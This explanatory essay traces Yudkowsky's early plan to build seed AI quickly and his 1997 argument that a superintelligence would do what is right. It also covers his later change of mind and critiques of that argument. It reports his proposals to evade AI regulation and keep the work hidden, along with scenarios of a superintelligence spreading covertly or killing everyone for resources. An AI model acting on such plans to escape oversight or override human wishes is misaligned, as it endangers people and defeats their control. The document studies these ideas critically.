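# Yudkowsky's "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth": his early plan to build superintelligence fast, and why he gave it up

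## The essay and the plan it looks back on

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, about a mistake he made in his teens. He had convinced himself that people should build superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in every field, as quickly as they could. By the time he wrote the essay, he believed that nobody should build such a mind with only a vague understanding of intelligence or morality. Most of the essay explains how he had persuaded himself to dismiss that objection.

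Yudkowsky published "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" on 19 September 2008, according to *Seq Rerun The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a notice from readers who later reread his posts in order. It appeared on Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson had started two years before as a blog about errors of reasoning. The title is a line from *Second Stage Lensmen*, a science fiction novel by E. E. Smith. Yudkowsky was twenty-nine. He dates his old argument to 1997 and calls his younger self "Eliezer1997". He was seventeen or eighteen that year, going by the birth date in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began.

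The essay is the fifth of twelve in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series about his intellectual history that later became Part X (the parts are lettered A to Z) of his book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The blog version ends with "To be continued" because the posts that follow describe his change of mind. The book version drops that line and replaces "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion".

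"The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" describes an argument but little of what the young Yudkowsky meant to do, and it gives no project, budget or date. He wrote it from memory. He warned that he did not trust his own assembly of "these old pieces", and he asked readers not to make him go back to his early writings, because that was "too much pain". Those writings survive, and they show what he proposed to build and why he was in such a hurry.

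### An AI industry in ten years

The fullest of them is Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he made public on 1 January 2000, when he was twenty. His announcement that day, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave the plan's length as 403 kilobytes and its target date as 2010. The copy that survives on a mirror site is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001. Its headings match the table of contents in the announcement, so the structure dates from January 2000, though he may have revised some of the wording later.

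Yudkowsky used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and what follows from it. As a goal, he defined it more narrowly as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level that was powerful enough to prevent disaster and decide what came next. He defined failure as any event that wiped out intelligent life throughout the Solar System. He planned to reach the goal by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to make the next redesign, until it is far above the human level.

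He thought only Eurisko, a program written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had ever come close. It had produced promising results in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky also thought a real mind was too complex for any single team with a realistic budget to build, so he planned to get a whole industry to do most of the work. The Web had grown in much the same way, with small groups writing a few shared protocols and everyone else adding the content.

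The shared part would be Aicore, an open-source AI architecture whose code anyone could use, read and improve. Programmers would extend it with modules for particular subjects, which Yudkowsky called "domdules". A module for cash-flow analysis, for example, would hold data structures to represent cash flows and small routines to detect simple facts about them. It would also need links to the rest of the system, so that the AI could understand what a design was for and invent new ones. General skills such as planning and prediction would come with the architecture. An AI that had already learned to look for anomalies could soon learn to look for them in cash flows.

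Alongside Aicore he wanted a new programming language, Flare, in which programs and data would both be written in XML, a text format that is easy to label and extend. A Flare program could carry notes about its own purpose and workings, and an AI could read them. This mattered because he distrusted the old promise of machines that replace experts and planned a more modest first product, an AI tool for writing and debugging software. He argued that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States and that companies would pay to make it cheaper. Working on source code would also give the AI practice in the skill that a self-improving program needs most.

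Once Aicore understood Flare well enough, it would be able to translate any program, including its own, into Flare and back into fast machine code. Copies of Aicore on computers around the world would pool what they had learned. This would lead to Elisson, the seed AI proper, with every level of its design explained in terms it could understand and change. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, because each gain in intelligence would improve its ability to make the next one. If the institute's own machines were too slow, its staff would "quietly" rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars.

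He gave so little thought to the years after success because of what he expected to happen next. The institute would keep a small laboratory in its basement with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Elisson would use these to develop full molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, within a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. The machines would spread and copy themselves out of sight until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Then Elisson would reveal itself, and the world's 150,000 daily deaths would stop. He added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base".

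Almost nothing the plan called for existed yet. Flare had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and Yudkowsky called the first version of Aicore "simply an idea". He guessed that Flare would need up to a year before its public release and that Aicore would take four years to find a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else. He admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic".

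Yudkowsky put the cost of starting the project at around $100,000, with $300,000 available so that it could survive for three years. That would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for himself to work on Aicore. He thought an institute with between $100 million and $1 billion should "definitely" be able to finish the project, and he hoped the money would come from Silicon Valley millionaires.

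Yudkowsky did not want governments involved. He expected a large part of the public to react badly, some from deeply held principles and some because "they learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek". He thought supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI development and be ready to evade the rules if that failed. He suggested keeping copies of all materials offshore, being prepared to move the project to Australia or even China, and writing the software so that contributors could keep working anonymously. The easiest path to the Singularity, he thought, was one that never attracted interest from politicians or television, but he doubted it would escape their attention for long.

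He was almost as wary of his own side. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is ready to run, but the institute's board of directors loses its nerve or starts demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. On who should decide how to program the last AI that humans would ever write, he answered, "Well, me, of course," and then, more generally, whoever knew most about the seed AI. He thought such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and that was enough for him. He wanted employment contracts that let the engineers leave and take the code with them.

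The plan did address safety. Yudkowsky saw a real possibility that the third version of Aicore could take off by itself, and for that version he called for a "safe" goal system (the part of an AI that determines what it tries to achieve) with almost all the precautions that a true AI would need. But this was one item in a long list of engineering tasks, and he gave more space to software patents.

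### The deadline

Yudkowsky thought superintelligence had to be built quickly because he expected the invention of nanotechnology to lead rapidly to nuclear war or to "nanowar", a war fought with self-replicating molecular machines. He thought such a war could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first. He initially gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after a run of laboratory results and new investment. His estimates were 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. Nanotechnology weapons would therefore arrive about ten years before the AI that might protect people from them. He judged that money and talent could speed up AI enough to close that gap, but that nothing could do the same for uploading.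 He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, and preferred 2005. He said explicitly that this was a deadline and not a forecast of the most likely date, which matters when later critics hold his early timelines against him.

The deadline shaped even minor decisions. He worried about patents because they last twenty years, and he expected nanowar before a patent on some essential algorithm would expire. In case nanotechnology arrived first, he wanted designs ready for survival stations in space and for a crude seed AI that could make up for its low intelligence by running on enormously fast molecular computers.

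To support his expectation of nanowar, Yudkowsky argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack them. He pictured several organisations racing for military uses, shutting others out, and then turning to blackmail or attack while people inside them tried to seize control. Yet he wrote that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and that he could not find an account of the stages through which nanotechnology would pass or what it could do at each. His whole timetable rested on this premise, which he held firmly even though he could not spell it out. His projection of the future without intervention "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons".

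Yudkowsky (1999) had expressed the same thought briefly in a mailing-list message the previous month, *Re: purpose of AIs*. He wrote that the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than human and so end human history "before it gets ugly", giving nanotechnological warfare as an example. Nobody could know what would come afterwards, he argued, because predicting what the AIs would do would require being as smart as they were. But he thought it was "probably better than sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up". Most unknown outcomes would look good compared with the disaster he treated as nearly certain.

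In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky accurately recalls why he had been in a hurry. He believed that intelligent life from Earth might not survive if nanoweapons came before superintelligence.

### Hurry or wait

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky set out a rule for choosing between actions. It is the standard rule of expected utility. List the possible futures, estimate how probable each one would be if you took the action, multiply each probability by the value of that future, and add up the results:

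value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action × value of the future)

The next step is to take the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky gave an example in which one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while for a second action the chances are 20% and 45%. He did not say which is better, and the answer depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a Singularity counts as +1, a nanowar as −*w* and anything else as 0, the first action scores 0.50 − 0.30*w* and the second 0.45 − 0.20*w*, so the second is better whenever *w* is greater than one half. Someone who thinks a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good should therefore accept a slightly smaller chance of a Singularity to reduce the risk of nanowar.

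He said that he never did the arithmetic himself, and that the rule was the wrong tool for a decision that depended on small differences in the numbers. He took from it a habit of looking at how far an action shifts the probabilities of different futures, and at how much those futures differ in value. He believed that life as we know it would end either in self-destruction or in the invention of better minds. It was therefore clear to him that shifting probability from the first outcome to the second came before everything else, and that there was no room to "be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

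An invented example shows how much depends on that last remark. Suppose hurrying gives an 80% chance of reaching a Singularity before a nanowar, and preparing more carefully first gives 60%. If every Singularity counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0, hurrying scores 0.80 and waiting scores 0.60, so each year of preparation seems only to give the weapons makers more time.

Now suppose that some Singularities are as bad as a nanowar and also count as 0. If a hurried one goes well one time in ten and a prepared one nine times in ten, the scores become:

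- hurry: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08
- wait: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Waiting is now almost seven times better, although the rule and the chances of winning the race are the same as before. With these chances, hurrying is better only if a hurried Singularity is more than three quarters as likely to go well as a prepared one (0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75). Someone who still fears nanowar can therefore favor waiting if they think preparation makes a large difference to the outcome.

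Yudkowsky had seen that one kind of Singularity might be better than another. He considered people who would prefer to get there by uploading humans, because a mind that began as a human might turn out nicer than one that began as an AI. He doubted that the starting point mattered, but argued that even if it did, these people shouldn't sabotage AI projects, because fighting within the movement would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. This is a fair argument against sabotage, but it doesn't address whether an AI project should itself slow down to improve its own odds. He could pass over that case because he already had an argument, which he dates to 1997, that a superintelligence would do what is right.

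### The Singularity Institute

The plan called for a nonprofit organisation to pay for the work, and one existed within seven months. Timelines dates the incorporation of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to 27 July 2000, and lists its founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's November 2005 copy of a Wikipedia article, gives the date as 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins. The 27 July date is safer because Timelines quotes the institute's own account of its incorporation.

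The institute's founding made much of the plan obsolete, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note he added at the top. He wrote that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. The institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, and three stages of a seed AI, designed by a private research team, replaced the long sequence of technologies. He made these changes because he had concluded from the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design document for the seed AI, that the job might take fewer resources than he had thought. The old plan would serve as a fallback. He did not mention safety in the note as a reason for this first revision.

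Flare lasted a while longer than the rest. The institute launched it in July 2001. According to *Yudkowsky*, it shelved the work less than a year later, after its analysts decided that inventing a language for the purpose only reflected ignorance of the theory they needed. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003.

Later accounts suggest that the institute set out to make AI safe, not only to build it. According to *Yudkowsky*, the founders talked at length about the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence, but that text was written five years after the events, when safety had become the organisation's main work. Timelines provides better evidence by quoting the purpose that the institute gave on its tax return for 2000: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI deliberately designed so that its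 actions benefit humanity. But charities file such a return after the year it covers, so the institute may have chosen this wording after its founding.

Messages from the time emphasized building superintelligence. In one that Atkins quoted on a mailing list, Yudkowsky, signing as the institute's research fellow, answered a question about the group's purpose with "We're here to build the superintelligence" and added that time was valuable. That October, Atkins (2000) gave a worried critic a thin assurance about safety in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*. Atkins told him that the institute should be the least of his concerns because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, in which programs arise through random variation and selection.

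Both aims were on record by the following spring. The Singularity Institute received its tax exemption in April 2001, and Yudkowsky supplied the notice that the Foresight Institute published. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* lists Friendly AI among the Singularity Institute's subjects of study, says the institute was starting to promote the idea to other AI projects, and gives its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". None of these texts dates from July 2000, so they cannot settle what the founders intended that month. The most likely reading is that the founders meant from the start to build a seed AI themselves, and that making it Friendly grew from one of the plan's engineering tasks into a declared aim over the next nine months. The institute published Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* shortly afterwards, in June 2001.

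## The argument that a superintelligence would do what is right

When Yudkowsky wrote "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth", he had just finished a series of posts on what morality is. He had held the story back until then because he wanted readers to be clear that Eliezer1997 had gotten it wrong. As he reconstructs the old argument, it begins with an admission that he did not know whether life has a meaning. It then goes on:

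1. If life has no meaning, every outcome has the same value and no action is better than any other. This possibility therefore drops out of any comparison between actions.
2. People should act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
3. Philosophers have argued about the question for 2,500 years without settling it, so it is probably too hard for humans.
4. A superintelligence could find the answer and would then act on it.
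5. So the right thing to do is to build one.

Yudkowsky had most of this argument in place by December 1996, when he was seventeen. In a mailing-list message that month, he explained what he meant by the meaning of life. Someone might, for example, cross a room to get a tissue, and want the tissue to stop an itch. Each goal is justified by the one it serves, and the chain usually ends in a goal that evolution or upbringing instilled. The meaning of life would be a goal at the top of the chain that justified itself. He had not found one, so he adopted an "Interim Meaning", which was to find the real one through the Singularity.

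Yudkowsky also had a reply to people who feared that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought they had to mean either that killing everyone is right, in which case nobody should stand in the way, or that nothing is right or wrong, in which case building the machine cannot be wrong. In a rougher version of the argument in the 1996 message, he wrote that if human lives have objective meaning, "the Powers" (superintelligent minds) "will know that". If they have none, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

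At that time he was confident that people would survive. Less than two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure that this would save anyone, because efficiency might require taking people apart. He did not change his plan, and said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race.

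His reply leaves out the possibility that the machine might kill everyone even if doing so is wrong. It also leaves out the possibility that people might still very much want to live even if there is no objective right and wrong.

### Why the meaningless case drops out

The first step of the argument is sound as mathematics. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, V(A) the value of action A if it does, and *c* the value of every action if it does not. Then:

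value of A = *p* × V(A) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

value of B = *p* × V(B) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the term (1 − *p*)*c* and leaves *p* × (V(A) − V(B)). As long as *p* is above zero, the better action is whichever would be better if life has a meaning, whether *p* is 90% or one in a million.

Yudkowsky used the step in this way at the time. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a set of guesses about life after the Singularity, he gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless but added that this "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". He would not worry about it unless the probability reached 100%. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities of different outcomes moved between 0% and 90%.

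In 2008 he pointed out that *c* does not have to be zero, since the term would cancel just as well if everything were worth 100. He had missed this because he thought of value as a kind of substance, so he treated its absence from a meaningless world as an amount, zero. But "nothing is good or bad" is a different claim from "all outcomes are equally good", which is a ranking in which every outcome ties. If nothing is good or bad, there is no ranking, and so no obvious number to use for *c*.

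Yudkowsky also made a more cautious argument in February 1997. He wrote that people who found out that life was meaningless could always give up then, but anyone who gave up too early could not undo it. He compared this to signing up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), which he thought worthwhile even at a 10% chance of success. The argument is a good reason to stay alive and keep looking for meaning, but a poor reason to build a superintelligence, which might also be irreversible.

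### Whether a superintelligence would care

The cancellation leaves only the case in which life has a meaning, and Yudkowsky did not know what that meaning was. In that case, building a superintelligence is the better choice only if it would find the meaning and act on it. The cancellation alone therefore does not favor building one, and the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step.

Looking back in 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had understood "should" as a pure force that makes minds act, so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that a reason able to move every possible mind would be what people mean by "right".

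Whether an act is right is a separate question from whether every mind would want to do it. If a proof made every mind that read it want to turn the planet into salt, that would not make doing so good. And cruelty could be wrong even if some minds understood perfectly well that it was wrong and did not care.

Yudkowsky did argue for part of this in *Singularity Analysis*. He claimed that truths are more stable than lies as a mind becomes more intelligent, and that "questions of morality are questions of truth". An AI that keeps redesigning itself has to carry its goals through every redesign. He thought arbitrary goals would fade at some stage and never return, while goals with good reasons behind them would gain support from everything else the AI knew. He gave an 85% chance that there was a point beyond which the rational goals were certain to prevail, and he was nearly certain that they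 would prevail in practice even if there was no such point. His evidence was that more intelligent people had a long tradition of replacing evolution's goals with their own.

This is plausible for beliefs, because a false belief leads to predictions that fail, but a goal makes no predictions. In *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he compared his own design with one he attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which starts with the goal of maximising joy and requires no justification for it. That AI could learn every fact without finding one that counts against joy. If it considered changing its goal, it would have to judge the change by its existing goal, and by that standard giving up on joy would look like a mistake.

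Yudkowsky's design was supposed to avoid this by giving the AI no fixed goal. He explained the idea for a general audience in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he updated in 2000. It opens by claiming that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". In a later part, Yudkowsky replaces the question of life's purpose with a more practical one, "Why should I get up in the morning?" He then asks whether an AI that starts with "a blank-slate goal system" can reason its way to any goals, and answers "Yes". A reader who still accepts the argument quotes this part in *Real meaning of life has been found*. Another reader, in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now?*, sums up his conclusion as the Singularity itself, which is close to the Interim Meaning of 1996. Yudkowsky was still directing a correspondent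 to the FAQ in January 2002.

The 2008 essay presents the argument as a reason for people to build a superintelligence. It leaves out that, in the FAQ, the AI was also meant to go through this kind of reasoning itself and get its goals from it. The argument therefore had to work on a machine as well as on a teenager who already cared about doing the right thing.

A reply to *Real meaning of life has been found* explains why a superintelligence might not do what is right. If the AI has no goals, nothing makes it calculate what is right. If it has some goal, discovering another gives it no reason to switch. In practice, a program that searches for the meaning of life also needs a test for recognising it, and the programmers have to write that test, so the search again depends on their own opinions about morality.

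None of this counts against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which do not depend on what anyone wants. A realist can believe that killing everyone is wrong, that a superintelligence would know this, and that it might do it anyway. Suppose life certainly has a meaning, and building a superintelligence is worth +10 if it acts on that meaning and −100 if it doesn't. With an 80% chance that it does, building it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Realists therefore have as much reason as anyone to worry about a superintelligence built in a hurry. The essay refutes the inference from "there are moral facts" to "a superintelligence will obey them", which many realists never made.

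### What people want

The argument also needs the premise that if there is no objective value, then nothing people want counts. Yudkowsky held this sincerely. In February 1997 he distinguished between a goal's value, which is how strongly it pulls on someone, and its justification. He illustrated this with a few lines of computer code in which survival has a value of 700 and an empty list of justifications. Dressing properly gets its value from two other goals, reproduction (400) and avoiding embarrassment (−300), giving 0.32 × 400 + (−0.74) × (−300) = 350. He tried to act on justifications and ignore the pull. He wrote that maximising intrinsic value was the only logical basis for a system of goals, and that "observer-arbitrary value is nothing to me".

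Consider an invented example without this premise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life has a meaning. If it does, building a superintelligence is worth +10. If it doesn't, the superintelligence kills everyone, which people would count as a loss of 100.

| | Life has a meaning (50%) | It has none (50%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, if wants count for nothing | +10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build, if wants count | +10 | −100 | −45 |
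| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison now depends on the probability *p*, which did not affect it before. Building is better than not building only if *p* is above about 91% (100 ÷ 110), and someone who gives meaninglessness a moderate probability cannot be that confident.

Another member of the mailing list saw the problem in March 1999. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" are not the only possibilities. A goal can have value to one person and nobody else, he argued, so subjective meaning "doesn't drop out of the equation". If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the AI might value the result and he might not, and both could be right. He would then be right not to support building it.

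Yudkowsky replied the same morning. He declined to go over the matter again, mostly because Fabulich had read an outdated section. Yudkowsky had since separated the AI's goal system from objective morality, so the AI only had to assume that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This may fix the design, since the AI can now run whether or not there are moral facts. But it makes Fabulich's worry worse, because people have no reason to expect that an option that is correct only to the AI will be good for them.

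By 2000 Yudkowsky had come to believe, as he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there turned out to be no meaning of life. He later said that his change of mind began with the idea that people's preferences might count in that case.

A defender of the original argument can still say that the −100 in the table is unjustified. If there is no objective value, then the death of everyone is not a loss, however much people dislike it. Their dislike is a fact about their brains and gives nobody a reason to do anything. On this view the −100 should be 0, and building comes out ahead by 5.

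### The realist's wager

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes this defence in *Against the normative realist's wager* (October 2022). His opponents believe that things matter, or matter much, only if there are facts about what people ought to do that do not depend on what anyone thinks and cannot be reduced to facts about the natural world. Some of them also think such facts probably don't exist, but propose to act as if they do, because they think nothing important is at stake otherwise. The essay links to Yudkowsky's history as a case where this wager affected what someone wanted to do.

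Carlsmith's main case against them is a thought experiment. Martha, an angel who knows the truth about morality, offers you a deal. If these irreducible facts exist, she will give you $100. If they don't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Someone who thinks the facts have a 1% chance of existing would gain a dollar on average, at a 99% risk of the burning. Carlsmith thinks this is obviously a bad deal, but someone who followed the wager in its extreme form would take it.

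His first explanation is that the wagerer has ignored the possibility that things matter in an entirely natural world, where joy and pain are important without any extra facts to make them so. Giving this no chance is overconfident, and even a small chance is enough to overturn the 1997 argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life has an objective meaning, a 5% chance that things matter in this ordinary way, and a 45% chance that nothing matters. Building is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 0, even if wants don't matter in the last case. If the 50% stays fixed and the chance that things matter in the ordinary way is above 5%, building is worth less than nothing.

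Carlsmith also questions whether wants should count for nothing in that last case. He defines nihilism as the view that there are no facts about what anyone ought to do, and contrasts it with "indifference-ism", the view that such facts exist and require people to be indifferent to everything. If nihilism is true, nothing requires anyone to be indifferent to burning children, and most people would go on caring. He imagines a court that decides whether to accept Martha's deal by asking a representative of each possible world whether it *should*. The nihilist desperately wants to refuse, but the judge disregards her because she has no "shoulds" to offer, so the court's rules determine the outcome in advance.

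The best reply is that deciding means working out what one should do. If some possible worlds contain a "should" in favor of the deal and none contains a "should" against it, one should accept, and any remaining reluctance is a psychological obstacle. Carlsmith concedes that people often think of decisions this way, but argues that a nihilist who finds a deer caught in barbed wire can still want it to go free and decide to untangle it without believing that she ought to.

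The reply makes the wager consistent but doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. A person who still gives weight to her own wants has made no error in arithmetic, and if nihilism is true, she has violated no rule either. So the 1997 argument cannot be the proof Yudkowsky took it for. It works for people who already agree that their wants count for nothing, as Yudkowsky did in February 1997.

But Martha's deal is weaker evidence than it first appears. One reader of Carlsmith's essay, who still finds a version of the wager attractive, wrote that they would refuse any such deal, even if the children's lives depended only on 2 + 2 being 4. If people would recoil from such a deal whatever it was about, their reaction may reveal little about their views on morality. Carlsmith also admits that his objections are harder to sustain against indifference-ism. He thinks taking the deal would be less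 bad if the moral facts ranked everything equally. This is the case that Yudkowsky's *c* describes correctly, but Carlsmith finds it very implausible.

### Three hard problems

According to an old objection, a superintelligence could not discover the meaning of life by thinking. Statements about what someone ought to do seem to follow only from other such statements, so pure logic can never supply the first one. Yudkowsky recalls answering that, by similar reasoning, a real thing can only come from another real thing, so nothing should exist. Since something does exist, he concluded that arguments of this form must go wrong somewhere.

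He therefore listed morality as one of three "hard problems", along with how conscious experience can arise from physical processes and why anything exists at all. He suspected that the three were connected. The feeling of pleasure, for example, was one of the best candidates for something good in itself, so understanding morality might first require understanding consciousness. Humans had failed to solve any of the three, and he thought that the answers probably lay outside human concepts and that only a superintelligence could find them. Consciousness in particular seemed to need new physics, perhaps involving quantum mechanics and tiny loops in time.

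His messages match this memory, except that in February 1997 he wrote that a self-justifying goal would have to be *engineered*, which required solving both the problem of existence and the problem of consciousness. He put the chance of success between 20% and 70%, depending on his mood that day. He spoke of engineering rather than discovery because he had "nothing to point to" in ethics, unlike with the universe and conscious experience. That remark undermines the comparison between ethics and the other two problems. People know that the universe exists and that they have experiences, so any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. Nobody has the same kind of evidence that a self-justifying goal exists, so the argument against one may be correct.

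In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that people cannot reason around their own confusion by treating it as an object and relating it to other confusing things. He considered the cancellation an example, because it let him put "life is meaningless" into a formula without knowing what he meant by it. He then saw no need to define meaning or intelligence precisely. Expected utility can handle uncertainty about which of several clear possibilities is true, but he had not made the possibilities clear. He came to think that calling an idea his best guess had not justified acting on it.

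He also blamed his uneven standards, since he asked whether he was allowed to believe his own views but whether he was forced to believe other people's. He was good at refuting people and rejected their arguments for any flaw he could find. He thought he would have found the gap in his own argument if he had treated it the same way. The exchange with Fabulich fits this description, because Fabulich plainly pointed out the gap and Yudkowsky responded by changing a detail of the design.

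Yet he did not think of himself as biased at the time. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he wrote that a good philosophy "is one that contradicts you, rather than conforming to your wishes". His own had taken away his certainty that he would survive, and he took this as a sign of its integrity. But it never contradicted another wish he describes in the same message. He had known how he would spend the rest of his life as soon as he read a sentence about the Singularity by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

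## What he says changed his mind

Yudkowsky told the rest of the story in four later posts, the last published eleven days after the essay. They describe how his mind changed over about two years, from a doubt in 2000 that he thought minor to a decision in late 2002 that he had to stop. Like the essay, the posts rely on his memory. In one, he admitted that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year".

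### A small hole in the argument

According to Yudkowsky's *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he still believed his 1997 argument in 2000. If that argument was right, nobody had a justified reason to fight over the Singularity. He found the idea of such a fight "unbearably stupid". Then he wondered whether some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless.

His first answer was that, on his own premises, such wishes would not count. But they were a problem for his plan if life does have a meaning. People do not know whether it does, so anyone who wants to live either way has a reason now to oppose his project and support one that would protect them. Their opposition could delay a superintelligence that would have done what is right. That loss would occur in the case where life has a meaning, which does not cancel out of his calculation, so he could not ignore it even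 by his own rules.

He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should really be doing what he thinks he is doing. Yudkowsky could not keep quiet, because he believed he should always be ready to have his thoughts broadcast to the world.

So he started to design a fallback morality, which meant deciding what programmers should write into a superintelligence if pure logic gave it no motives. Until then he had relied on the machine to find out what is right. Now he had to describe a morality in terms a computer could use, and as he worked on the details, the subject slowly became less mysterious to him. In 2008 he thought that only the decision to work this out had mattered, not his reasons for it.

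Yudkowsky credits his perfectionism. He could have said the problem was too hard or the world had no time, but he wanted to repair what looked like a tiny flaw in an otherwise perfect theory. That can't be the whole explanation, because Fabulich had raised nearly the same objection in March 1999 and Yudkowsky had brushed it off. The most likely difference is that the thought now threatened agreement over the project and his honesty towards the man funding it, both of which he cared about.

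### A contingency plan

By 2001 Yudkowsky was working full time on AI morality, but he had not admitted to any important mistake. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalls treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Because he now had something else to try if the 1997 argument was wrong, he found it easier to admit a 10% chance of error, and later 20%.

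Looking back, he thought this gradual retreat had also done harm, because each shift gave him a chance to repair the case for his strategy and none was big enough to make him question the strategy itself. He later thought that when he gave up the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, he should have reconsidered everything he had built on it. Instead he went over his old arguments against banning or regulating new technology. He still expected the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

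Changing a belief in small steps is not a mistake in itself, but a plan based on that belief may need to change all at once. If everyone dying would be ten times as bad as a good superintelligence would be good, as in the earlier examples, the first 10% of doubt was already enough to rule out the original plan. He could justify going ahead only if the fallback made disaster much less likely.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long document that the institute published on 15 June 2001, is about the fallback. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He still expected such systems to go far beyond the human level, so he ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He also thought designers should assume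 that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

Yudkowsky still had to work out the AI's own goals. He didn't want to give it a list of commands, because a Friendly AI should be able to find the right action in situations its programmers had not foreseen. He imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI controlling the traffic would need that shared aim, and could then find out for itself which side was safer.

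He also wanted the AI to be able to correct its makers. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was, and it would redesign itself if someone later wrote a better theory of friendliness. As in 1997, he hoped the AI's moral judgment could surpass its builders', but the design no longer relied on intelligence alone to supply that judgment. He discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem, and turns the Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone. He noted that the story alarms people because they can tell at once that this is unfriendly. If designers could give an AI a full understanding of how people make that judgment, they might not need to compromise on safety.

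*Creating Friendly AI* shows that he took up safety while he still wanted to build AI fast. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but he asked people to build AI differently rather than wait. In the headings of his policy chapter, he put minus signs next to regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether), and a plus only next to "selective support". The document also served as background to a set of guidelines with features that AI projects might have to include "in the near future".

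In 2008 Yudkowsky recalled that after he stopped assuming AI was harmless, he did at least abandon his idea of a huge open-source project. He may remember his new concern with safety as having more to do with that decision than it did, since the note he added to the old plan did not give safety as a reason.

### What the old design would have done

Yudkowsky says his view finally changed when he understood the idea of an optimization process, anything that steers the world toward a narrow set of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traces the idea to his work in 2002 on the paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". He had been comparing blind natural selection with human intelligence, which looks ahead. A reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that the AI he described was still very like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably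 be too hard for people to design.

A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. It featured a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome to happen, though the effect was not a mind and had not evolved. If it forced C to happen, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. This gave him a third example alongside minds and evolution, and he saw that all three squeezed the future "into a narrow region of the possible".

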